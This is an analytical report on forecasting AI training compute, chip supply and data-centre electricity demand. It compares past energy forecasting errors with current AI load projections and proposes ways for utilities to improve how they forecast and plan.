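Utilisation can add even less. EPRI puts it at 30 to 40% of a chip's theoretical peak, so even perfect utilisation would only roughly triple output. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can double a chip's theoretical output, but only once. Extrapolating a trend fitted across such a switch will overestimate later growth.

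### Projections made from 2018 to 2022

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. OpenAI did not forecast that this trend would continue, but thought it worth preparing for the implications as long as the trend lasted. Six more years at that pace would have multiplied compute by 2.4 million, while doubling every six months would have multiplied it by 4,096. The table compares both projections with actual growth.

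| Basis | Doubling time | Growth over six years |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2018 trend, extended | 3.4 months | 2.4 million-fold |
| Six-month doubling | 6 months | 4,096-fold |
| Actual trend of the ten largest models since 2018 | 5.8 months | About 5,500-fold |
| Actual growth of the largest single run, 2018 to 2024 | About 9 months | About 300-fold |

The last two rows differ because OpenAI's chart ended with AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program trained with about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, far more than most other models of its time. By mid-2024 the largest training runs had reached about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Extending OpenAI's trend from AlphaGo Zero gives a 2024 figure over 7,000 times too high. Even a six-month doubling time, which describes the ten largest models well, gives a figure 13 times too high if the projection starts from AlphaGo Zero.

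The largest training runs fell behind OpenAI's trend almost as soon as the company published it. A forum post, *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, found that the compute used in the largest runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, when the trend implied more than ten doublings. The obvious reason is cost. Compute that doubles every 3.4 months grows 11.5-fold a year, so if computing power per dollar improves by 49% a year, spending has to grow 7.7-fold a year. At that rate, spending of $1 million on a run in 2018 would have grown to about $210 billion six years later.

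*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla et al., 2022) used a larger set of models and found that training compute had doubled about every six months since 2010. It fitted a separate trend to the largest models since late 2015, with a doubling about every ten months. Both trends have held up well. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, updated in September 2025, still gives growth of 4.4-fold a year since 2010, or a doubling every 5.6 months. The ten-month trend would have given a 147-fold rise from 2018 to 2024, half the actual rise.

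Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, projected spending and hardware separately in a 2020 report on when transformative AI might arrive. She assumed that the most expensive training run would cost about $1 billion in 2025, that this cost would then double roughly every two years, and that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years.

Cotra's figure for 2025 was good. Grok 4, which xAI released that year, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. On H100s at 35% utilisation, that is 400 million chip-hours, or $800 million at $2 an hour. But her later assumptions imply that compute will grow only 1.9-fold a year, or 23-fold from 2025 to 2030, whereas growth of 5-fold a year would multiply it by 3,125. Both projections start from roughly the same level, but the gap between them will be clear within a few years. Company budgets so far point to faster growth than Cotra assumed.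 Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, though this covers all its computing, not just one training run.

### Four limits for 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI asked whether training compute could physically keep growing 4-fold a year. At that rate, training runs would grow from 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024 to about 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030. Epoch estimated the largest run that each of four limits would allow.

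| Limit | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) | What the range mostly reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | One developer gathers 2 to 45 GW across several sites |
| Chips | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents are available for training |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | How much images and video add to text |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 | How much data a model can process at once |

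The amount of compute that training data can support grows faster than the data itself. Developers usually enlarge a model and its training data in proportion, so 30 times as much text supports a model 30 times as large, which takes 900 times as much compute to train. Latency, the time chips need to pass results to one another, also limits training runs. A model trains on one batch of data after another, and each batch has to go through all the model's layers in order, so adding chips can't shorten a run below the time these steps take.

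Epoch AI concluded that training runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible, limited first by power and then by chips. All the limits must allow such a run, which is less likely than any particular one allowing it. If power, chips and data each had an independent 80% chance of allowing the run, the combined chance would be 51%. In practice the chances are linked, because the same investment pays for both chips and power, and Epoch AI's model allows for that.

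The analysis assessed feasibility but did not consider whether anyone would pay for a cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars. It would therefore not be proved wrong if the largest training run in 2030 were smaller than it found feasible.

Epoch AI assumed that chip production would grow by 30 to 100% a year and that each new chip would be 44% faster than one from the year before. At those rates, the computing power produced would grow 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year. The actual rate, about 2.5-fold, is in the upper half of that range. In 2024 Epoch AI also expected about 30 GW of American data-centre capacity for AI in 2030, but in a report with EPRI a year later it considered more than 50 GW plausible.

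### The largest runs in 2025 and 2026

In September 2026, the largest training run in Epoch AI's records was still Grok 4. With 4-fold annual growth from 2024, the record would have reached about 9 × 10^26 FLOP by then, almost twice Grok 4's compute. Yet Epoch AI still estimates growth since 2020 at about 5-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6-fold. A rate fitted over six years barely changes when the record doesn't rise for one year, so this estimate is weak evidence of growth in 2026.

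Developers could have carried out a larger training run than Grok 4's, the largest publicly known. OpenAI used 0.2 GW of computing capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Its computing power grew faster than its power capacity because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI estimates that computing power rose 17-fold over the two years, to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. A tenth of those, running for 100 days at 35% utilisation, would match the compute used to train Grok 4. Either some company has already passed the record without saying so or companies are choosing to use their chips for other things, and probably both.

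Outsiders have to estimate the training compute of most leading models since GPT-4, because their developers no longer publish it. The commonly cited figure for GPT-4 itself, 2 × 10^25 FLOP, is also an estimate. Some figures in Epoch AI's database come from leaks or partial information about hardware. If a six-year trend is drawn by joining the first point to the last, and the last point is off by a factor of three, estimated growth of 5-fold a year could really be 4.2-fold or 6.0-fold. Fitting a line through many models reduces this error, but not if the estimates for recent models are all too high or all too low.

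Company totals are uncertain too. OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its capacity over several years. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Google DeepMind's capacity at the end of 2025 is wide, from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, because Google does not say how it divides its chips between DeepMind, its cloud customers and its other products.

According to more recent data in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic's spending on compute is quadrupling each year and OpenAI's is tripling. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

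Chip supply eventually limits such growth. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, and total capacity grew about 2.6-fold in a year. If these companies started with a quarter of the total and their compute grew 4-fold a year while total capacity kept growing 2.6-fold, they would need all of it after a little over three years. Epoch AI notes that growth at the top developers will then depend on total chip production, and that speeding up production would require dramatic economic changes, since investment is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

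### How much power one run needs

Power grows more slowly than compute, because chips become more efficient and longer runs spread the work over more time:

growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in run length × growth in efficiency)

If training compute grows 4-fold a year, run length 1.26-fold and energy efficiency 1.4-fold, the power needed for a training run grows 2.3-fold. This is close to the 2.2-fold a year that EPRI found for the largest runs from 2018 to 2025. GPT-4 was trained on a cluster drawing about 22 MW, while xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were trained on one with a peak capacity of around 150 MW.

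EPRI projects that the largest training runs will need 1 to 2 GW in 2028 and 4 to 16 GW in 2030. At 16 GW, one run would need more than 1% of US generating capacity. The range mainly reflects growth of 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year. The faster rates arise because EPRI expects run length to grow by only 10 to 20% a year from now on, so the same compute needs more chips running at once.

Epoch AI's 2024 analysis shows how much an estimate of power demand depends on the assumed length of the training run. It started with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which needed 27 MW, and considered a run with 5,000 times as much compute. It assumed chips 4 times as efficient, a further doubling of efficiency from 8-bit arithmetic, and a run 3 times as long. Together, these assumptions reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the larger run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 GW. With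 the run length unchanged, the estimate would have been about 17 GW.

But EPRI warns that the factors in this formula affect one another. If runs can't get longer, a developer may accept a smaller increase in compute instead of finding three times the power. More efficient chips may also lead to larger runs instead of lower power use, a rebound effect. Extrapolating power directly avoids this problem and gives the lower end of EPRI's range.

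A run's power demand also differs from a site's. Google has trained models across several data centres in different metropolitan areas, so a 4 GW run may not need a single 4 GW grid connection. A site built for one large run also keeps drawing power afterwards, because its owner will use the expensive chips for other work. Utilities therefore need to know how large sites will be and when they will open, and a forecast of the largest run doesn't include either.

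The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In November 2026 the largest known site was Colossus 2 in Memphis, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, and the largest sites were approaching a gigawatt of power. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. If no other site has overtaken it by then, the record will have doubled about every 11 months over that period instead of every seven.

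Longer building times are one reason to expect slower growth. xAI built the first Colossus in 122 days, but Epoch AI says one to two years is more typical for a large cluster, and about two years for a gigawatt site. If a company waits to see the results of each cluster before paying for one ten times as large, its compute grows 10-fold a year when each step takes one year, but only 3.2-fold a year when each step takes two.

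### What training compute no longer covers

When OpenAI published its 2018 trend, the compute used in the largest training run was a reasonable guide to how much compute its developer needed. The largest run is now a small part of a developer's total compute. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared the cost of the final training runs for released models with their developers' total spending on R&D compute.

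| Company | Period | Spending on R&D compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, generating synthetic training data and models that the companies never released. The two Chinese companies disclosed their total spending when they went public, but Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final runs. These figures are shares of spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of computing operations because experiments leave chips idle more often.

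In 2025 OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference. If final training runs still took a tenth of the research budget, they used about 5% of the company's compute. In a rougher estimate from 2025, Epoch AI split AI power about equally between training, experiments and inference. The spending figures are better evidence on final runs, but they cover only three companies.

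A forecast of the largest training run can be right and still miss total demand for compute. Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute: 5 for final training runs, 45 for experiments and 50 for inference. A forecaster correctly predicts that final runs will double and assumes that everything else will too, for a total of 200 units. If experiments triple and inference grows fivefold, the company will need 395.

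In pre-training, a model learns to predict large amounts of existing text. Developers now add a lot of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from a score. These attempts require generating long answers, which uses chips less efficiently. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 15 to 35% for pre-training but at most 20% for reinforcement learning. At 25% and 10% respectively, reinforcement learning needs two and a half times as many chip-hours for the same number of operations. Converting a FLOP forecast into electricity at the pre-training utilisation would then underestimate demand, though chips also draw somewhat less power while waiting for data.

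EPRI expects reinforcement learning to keep total training compute growing even if pre-training slows. A forecast that covers only pre-training could therefore show growth levelling off while data centre load continues to rise.

### Compute, benchmarks and revenue

More training compute usually produces a better model, but compute and capability can diverge for years. EPRI reports that DeepSeek matched leading American models with about a tenth of the compute. By contrast, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 had more pre-training data than any earlier model, but that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Since the first reasoning models in September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's index of capabilities has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. This faster progress can be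 explained without a similar acceleration in training compute.

Some estimates of training compute are based on a model's capabilities. For example, Epoch AI inferred the training compute of Claude 3 Opus from its benchmark scores. Using such an estimate to test whether compute predicts benchmark scores would be circular.

Recent forecasts of AI capability have tended to be too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026,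 but it reached $100 billion by July.

Not every forecast missed. In a survey that Epoch AI reviewed, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, which was almost exactly right, although the same forecasters were 20 percentage points too low on a test of hacking skills. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

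None of these results measures compute. Better algorithms can raise benchmark scores, so FrontierMath scores could have risen just as fast with smaller training runs. Revenue is more relevant, because developers use it to buy chips. If forecasters underestimated revenue, they probably also underestimated what developers could afford. But a company with more customers may spend the extra revenue on inference, which raises electricity demand without making the largest training run bigger.

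Todd attributes many of his misses to caution about a recent acceleration. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. Someone who made the same compromise with OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling in 2018 would still have forecast far too much compute.

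## Which forecasting failures carry over to AI

Past forecasting errors are a guide to new forecasts only where the same causes apply. Utilities overestimated demand in the 1970s because they extrapolated old growth rates and ignored prices. Energy agencies underestimated solar power because they treated costs and policies as nearly fixed. Correcting AI forecasts based on the utilities' record would lower them, while using the solar record would raise them.

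### The argument over the energy analogy

Bessasparis and colleagues, who advise utilities, draw the closest parallel with the 1970s. They argue that the worst energy forecasts failed because people assumed past trends would continue, and they see the same "belief in uninterrupted progress" today. Similarly, Koomey says analysts have for decades tended to overestimate how much energy computing uses. London Economics International (2025) finds an "inherent bias" in data-centre forecasts, which it attributes partly to the way developers do business.

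Others reject the parallel. McKinsey's *Powering AI* concludes that the power industry probably does not risk building too much, and expects a short-term shortfall instead. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI* argues that current electricity policies date from a period of little growth, and that new periods of growth are inevitable even if nobody can predict them well. This is a fair objection to relying on the western utilities' record after 2000, when demand hardly grew. But a utility can't work out how much to build by 2030 just from knowing that growth will return at some point.

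Forecasters are also now revising upward, whereas in the 1970s each new forecast was lower than the last. *Forecasting for Large Loads* (Wilson and Meyer, 2025) reports that American utilities' combined forecast of five-year growth in peak load rose from 24 GW in 2022 to 166 GW in 2025. These repeated increases look more like the record of solar forecasts. However, solar forecasters were catching up with panels already installed, while much of the increase in utilities' forecasts comes from requests for sites that don't yet exist.

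National electricity use has already risen more than 4% since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, more than it grew over the previous 15 years. The growth has been uneven, though. In *My keynote address for the Ohio Manufacturers' Association*, Koomey (2026) compared four utility areas in Ohio and found significant growth in only one, AEP Ohio's.

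The causes of error differ too. Wilson and Meyer note that large loads don't follow population or economic growth, so the western utilities' main mistake, expecting too strong an economy, has no exact counterpart in AI forecasting. AI load depends more on how much a few companies invest. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that current trends can continue until 2030, but that a loss of investor confidence, tight regulation or a shortage of chips or energy could slow them. Automating AI research could speed them up. On balance, the errors of the 1970s are a better reason to be cautious about long commitments than to lower the forecasts.

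### The failures compared

In the table, "too high" means the failure would probably make a forecast exceed the outcome. The evidence is strong if forecasts of that quantity have already gone wrong in this way, moderate if the cause is clearly present but there are few outcomes to check, and weak if the case rests mainly on analogy.

| Failure | Chip supply | Data-centre power | Training compute |
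|---|---|---|---|
| Constant growth assumed | Either way (strong) | Either way (moderate) | Too high (strong) |
| Technical change missed | Either way (weak) | Either way (strong) | Either way (moderate) |
| Policy held fixed | Either way (moderate) | Either way, mostly locally (moderate) | Too high (weak) |
| Price response ignored | Too high at first, then too low (moderate) | Slightly too high (weak) | Too high (moderate) |
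| Requests counted as demand | Too high (moderate) | Too high (strong) | Too high (weak) |
| Interested forecasters | Either way (moderate) | Too high (moderate) | Either way (weak) |
| Ranges too narrow | Either way (moderate) | Either way (moderate) | Either way (weak) |

More than half the cells are marked "either way", so no single correction would improve all AI forecasts. For chip supply, anyone who extrapolated the sixfold growth of 2023 would have forecast far too much, while London Economics International assumed the growth rate of the whole chip industry and forecast too little. For training compute, the evidence points only to forecasts that are too high, because extending OpenAI's 2018 trend gave a figure thousands of times too high within six years.

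The price entries in the chip column describe two stages of a shortage. High prices first drive some buyers away, so a forecaster who ignores prices expects too many sales. If prices stay high, manufacturers build more factories, and the same forecaster then expects too few.

A forecaster's interests can also work in either direction, since utilities can gain from high load forecasts and chip makers from low sales forecasts.

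Policy changes would mostly affect where data centres are built. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that at least nine states have considered repealing their tax breaks for data centres and that New York has considered halting large projects for a year. Many developers would build elsewhere, so forecasts would be too high in some states and too low in others.

### Connection requests and local forecasts

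Counting developers' requests for power as demand is the failure most likely to carry over, and it should distort local forecasts several years ahead the most. Suppose a developer will build one 1 GW data centre and has applied to four utilities, each with an equal chance of getting it. If each utility counts the project in full, their forecasts add up to 4 GW. If each counts a quarter of it, the forecasts add up to the correct 1 GW, but three utilities expect 250 MW that never comes and the fourth gets 750 MW more than it planned for. Discounting requests can therefore correct the national total, but utilities still won't know how much capacity to build.

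Wilson and Meyer report that about half of the data-centre load planned for the next several years is in projects of 1 GW or more, so one cancellation can greatly change a utility's forecast. National forecasters can check their total against chip supply, but a utility can't do the same for its own area because nobody knows in advance which county the chips will go to.

Requests for later years are less reliable because developers have committed less to them. In May 2026, Georgia Power had large-load requests that could reach 68 GW in 2032, about four times its record peak. According to RMI's *Planners Have Tools to Manage Large Load Forecast Uncertainty. Are They Working?*, developers had made no binding commitments for more than 60 GW of that. Even nearer dates are doubtful. RMI cites a JP Morgan estimate, also from May, that builders had not started on over 60% of the data-centre capacity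 originally planned for 2027.

One objection is that a few very rich companies are behind much of this demand and can pay for what they request, unlike many of the small utilities' customers in the 1970s. But they can also afford to withdraw. *Large Load Tariffs and Load Forecasting* (Navarro and Knoll, 2026) uses Microsoft's reported cancellation of up to 2 GW of planned capacity in early 2025 to show that even well-funded developers do so. Forecasters can more easily ask about buyers' plans when there are few of them, but relying on the answers is riskier.

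A better objection is that power is scarce. A utility with 68 GW of requests could fill 17 GW of new capacity even if three quarters of the requests were dropped, because another developer would take each abandoned place. Inflated requests therefore needn't lead to idle power plants, and McKinsey could still be right to expect a shortfall. But this holds only while power is scarce. Once developers can get connections easily, they have no reason to apply in several places, and the duplicate requests will disappear from every utility's list at about the same time.

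Utilities can also discount requests too heavily. Wilson and Meyer describe a complaint from STACK Infrastructure, a data-centre company, that Silicon Valley Power had planned for much less load than STACK requested. STACK said this left a finished building without the power it needed to attract tenants.

### Fixed assumptions and short-lived machines

Solar forecasters underestimated fast growth because they assumed that the fastest-changing factors would stay fixed. The same assumption causes larger errors in AI, where growth is faster. Epoch AI compared growth in training compute, about 4-fold a year in 2024, with growth in solar capacity, 1.5-fold a year from 2001 to 2010. At those rates, a forecaster using year-old figures would have started about a third too low for solar capacity and three quarters too low for training compute.

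The way people use AI is also changing. Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* describes a move from chat to reasoning models, which generate more text for each task, and then to agents. A forecaster who multiplied the number of users by the energy of a typical chat would have missed both changes. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

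Electricity has the same uses however cheap solar panels become. Demand for AI, by contrast, could jump when models become able to do a new kind of work, or stall if they disappoint investors, as happened in two earlier "AI winters". Xie and colleagues point out that efficiency gains often widen the range of plausible demand, because they both cut the energy per task and speed up adoption. When a forecast relies on fixed assumptions about AI, planners should therefore widen its range, and only sometimes raise its central figure.

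Short hardware lives also distinguish AI from the energy cases, but their effect is less obvious. In the earlier example, accelerators last five years and annual shipments repeatedly double, from 1 million to 16 million. Suppose sales then fall 75%, to 4 million a year, and stay there.

| Years after the peak in sales | Shipments (millions) | Installed base (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 31 |
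| 1 | 4 | 34 |
| 2 | 4 | 36 |
| 3 | 4 | 36 |
| 4 | 4 | 32 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 |

The installed base keeps growing for two years after sales collapse, because the machines being retired were bought when sales were small. It then falls by 44% in two years. If power per machine stayed the same, electricity use would rise and fall with the installed base. A utility could look at its meters three years after the bust and conclude that its forecast had been right.

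Such a fall would come early in the life of a power plant built to serve the load. Yet Wilson and Meyer found no large-load forecast that considered anything other than steady operation once a site reached full demand. The western utilities at least had existing factories and households to sustain most of their load, whereas a data centre's owner has to decide every few years whether to replace the computing equipment that uses most of its electricity.

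### Prices and quantities of computing power

Prices of computing power should be harder to forecast than quantities over the next year or two because, as with oil, supply can't expand quickly. Suppose a new model makes AI useful for more work, and demand for rented chips jumps by 20% at the current price. If supply is fixed and the price elasticity of demand is 0.5, rental prices have to rise by 44% to bring demand back to what is available, while the number of chips in use stays the same.

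Long contracts reduce this effect for the companies that have them, because their costs stay the same when short-term rents rise. But contracted chips are not available to anyone else, so the remaining market is smaller and its prices probably swing more.

The comparison with oil gets weaker over longer periods because the quantity of computing power changes much faster than the quantity of oil. If a forecaster expects computing power to double every year and it instead grows 2.5-fold every year, the forecast is 20% too low after one year and 67% too low after five, which is an error of about a factor of three. The typical spread of EIA's oil price errors after five years was a factor of 1.9. The quantity of computing power in 2030 may be as hard to forecast as its price.

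### When chips and power both limit growth

If either chips or power can run short, combining an accurate forecast of each still gives too high a figure.

Suppose chip supply will allow either 50 or 90 units of AI computing, with equal chance, and power supply will independently do the same. Each limit averages 70. Output can't exceed the lower of the two, so the four equally likely cases are:

| Chips allow | Power allows | Output |
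|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 50 | 90 | 50 |
| 90 | 50 | 50 |
| 90 | 90 | 90 |

Output averages 60, so a forecast of 70 is about 17% above the average outcome, even though neither the chip analyst nor the power planner is biased. Adding a third independent limit of the same kind, such as buildings, lowers the average to 55. Utilities would also have spare capacity more often than they expected. Power supply averages 70 and power use averages 60, so 10 units stand idle on average.

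The size of the effect depends on how the limits are related. If the same investment boom pays for both chips and power, the two may rise and fall together. In the extreme case where they are always equal, output averages 70 after all. If money spent on one leaves less for the other, they might move in opposite directions, and output would always be 50.

Companies can also get round a power shortage by building their own gas plants or sending chips to countries with spare power. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the capacity of AI data centres at about 30 GW at the end of 2025 and argues that power is less of a bottleneck in the United States than many people think. If so, chips are the main limit and the correction is small. The correction is probably larger for a single region, because a developer with chips but no grid connection there builds somewhere else.

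### Combining errors across factors

A forecast of data-centre electricity multiplies several uncertain factors, and its total error depends on whether they go wrong together. Suppose the typical errors, in logarithms, are 0.20 for the number of accelerators, 0.15 for server power per accelerator, 0.25 for utilisation and 0.05 for PUE. If the errors are independent, some cancel out, and the total is the square root of the sum of their squares:

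√(0.20² + 0.15² + 0.25² + 0.05²) = 0.36

If the errors always move together, they add up to 0.65. For a forecast of 500 TWh, a typical error of 0.36 gives a range of about 350 to 715 TWh, and an error of 0.65 gives about 260 to 960 TWh.

The truth probably lies between these figures. In a boom, companies would buy more chips and also keep them busier, so both errors would have the same sign. In a chip shortage, the errors would have opposite signs, because companies with too few chips use them harder. Koomey and colleagues describe growth in computing and gains in efficiency as deeply uncertain, and the rebound effect links those two as well.

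By this calculation, utilisation is also the factor most worth measuring. If the errors are independent, halving the error in utilisation lowers the total error from 0.36 to 0.28, while knowing PUE perfectly would lower it by less than 0.01. Planners also seem to have the poorest data on utilisation. Bessasparis and colleagues found in meter data from one large utility's area that fewer than half of the data centres averaged above 80% of their own peak load, yet many planners assume an average above 90% of peak or of the power requested.

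Errors add up across regions too. Wilson and Meyer warn that duplicate requests and late equipment affect many utilities at once, so small errors in each forecast can produce a large national one. If ten utilities each have a typical error of 2 GW, their total would typically be off by about 6 GW if the errors were independent and by 20 GW if they were all in the same direction.

### Forecasts that change what happens

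Unlike a weather forecast, a load forecast can affect what it predicts. In January 2026, PJM lowered its load forecasts for the next few years, though it cut the forecast for the summer 2026 peak by only 0.7%. Energy Connects' *Key US Power Grid Cuts Demand Outlook on Overstated AI Boom* reports that shares in the power producer Vistra fell by as much as 3.1% that day. The forecast determines how much capacity PJM buys, and investors evidently expected it to affect Vistra's income.

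High forecasts can reduce demand by raising prices. Data centres would hardly respond, because electricity is a small part of their costs, but other customers would. Suppose a region expects 10 GW of new data centres on top of 130 GW of load from other customers. If higher bills lead those other customers to use 2% less, their load falls by 2.6 GW. The regional forecast could then be too high even if the data centre forecast was exactly right.

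Investment, by contrast, can help make a demand forecast come true. Bessasparis and colleagues argue that available power has become the main factor in where developers build. A utility that expects data centres and builds power plants for them is therefore more likely to get them, including some that would otherwise have gone to neighbouring utilities. Expected demand can also keep old plants open. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) gives the example of the Bowen coal plant in Georgia, which may run until 2038 instead of closing in 2035, largely because of expected data centres.

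Low forecasts can be even more self-fulfilling. If developers want 12 GW but a utility forecasts 8 GW and builds for 8 GW, the load will be 8 GW and the forecast will appear exactly right. If the utility instead forecasts and builds for 16 GW, the load will be 12 GW and the forecast will be 33% too high. Both forecasts missed demand by 4 GW, but only the high one shows an error against metered load. While power is scarce, a scorecard based on metered load will therefore make cautious forecasters look more accurate than they were. It should also record how many customers were ready to use power but couldn't get it.

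### Better forecasting practice

Forecasters should publish every version of a forecast and keep the old ones available, with the year, area and quantity each figure refers to. They should also state their assumptions, such as whether the forecast allows for a shortage of chips or power. Otherwise it is hard to tell whether a figure changed because expectations changed or because it was defined differently.

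Someone then has to score the forecasts. In December 2025, Wilson and Meyer couldn't find a single published test of a large-load forecast, which made PJM's report the following May a real improvement. Forecasters needn't wait until 2030 to learn something. For each project, a utility can already compare five things with what it expected:

- whether the site opened
- when it opened
- how much of the requested power it drew at its peak
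- how quickly its load grew
- how steadily it used power

Many utilities use a single discount to account for both sites that never open and sites that use less power than they requested, which hides how much of each they expect. A forecast that reduces 1,500 MW of requests to 500 MW could mean that a third of the sites will open and use all the power they requested, or that two thirds will open and use half. The total is the same, but the second case needs twice as many grid connections.

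Forecasts should list contracted load separately from requested load. Contracted load is more informative when the terms are stricter. AEP Ohio's list of requests fell from 30 GW to 13 GW after regulators approved a tariff that makes data centres pay for 12 years for at least 85% of the power they request, even if they don't use it. RMI reports that AEP Ohio's forecast for 2030 fell by about a third and that a similar change halved Indiana Michigan Power's. The lower forecasts aren't necessarily right, since the stricter terms may also have driven away some serious customers.

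The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Load Forecasting Enhancement Act* (April 2026) calls for a report on best practices that would cover the accuracy and transparency of forecasts and whether large customers have made financial commitments.

Published ranges for data centre demand should be much wider. The grid operator MISO's low, middle and high cases assume growth of 13, 14 and 15% a year, which puts the high case only 9% above the middle one after ten years. EIA's errors over the same horizon had a typical spread of 8.6% for total US electricity sales, which are far easier to forecast than data centre demand. Intervals based on past errors would be better, but forecasters of AI load have few past errors to use. For now, they could start with the revisions between successive forecasts. The Electric Power Research Institute raised its scenarios for 2030 by 60% in two years, so for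 a forecast made that far ahead, a high case less than 60% above the central one would be hard to justify.

Forecasts need a separate range for peak load. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li et al., 2026) points out that using less energy per unit of AI output doesn't necessarily lower peak demand.

Even good ranges will leave planners unsure, so they should prefer decisions they can revise. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists suggests looking for investments that make sense in most scenarios, such as a power plant needed in seven out of nine. This is sensible if the scenarios rest on different assumptions, but if all seven rely on the same forecast of chip sales, an error in that forecast could affect them all.

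A utility can estimate the value of waiting. Suppose a plant costs $2 billion and would be worthless without a particular data centre, which has a 40% chance of never coming. Building now wastes $800 million on average. For $100 million, the utility can hold the site and a place in the queue for turbines for a year, by which time it will know whether the data centre is coming. Waiting then saves $700 million on average before counting the cost of delay, which matters only in the 60% of cases where the data centre comes. The utility should wait unless a year's delay would cost more than about $1.2 billion.

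For a large AI site, the delay could easily cost the developer more than that. If so, the developer should be willing to guarantee the cost of the plant, and the utility can then start at once without putting its other customers at risk. But the guarantee has to last long enough, and Navarro and Knoll warn that contracts usually cover a shorter period than utilities plan for. If a plant runs for 30 years and the customer has committed to 12, somebody else bears the risk for the other 18.

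Agreements to reduce load at busy times are easier to change than power plants. In 2025, Google agreed with Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority to cut back some of its machine-learning work when the grid is short of power. If load grows faster than expected, a utility can use such an agreement more often, and if load grows more slowly, the utility has avoided building a plant it doesn't need. The amount of flexible load will depend on how much of the work is training rather than answering users' queries. Wilson and Meyer found that few large-load forecasts account for flexibility.
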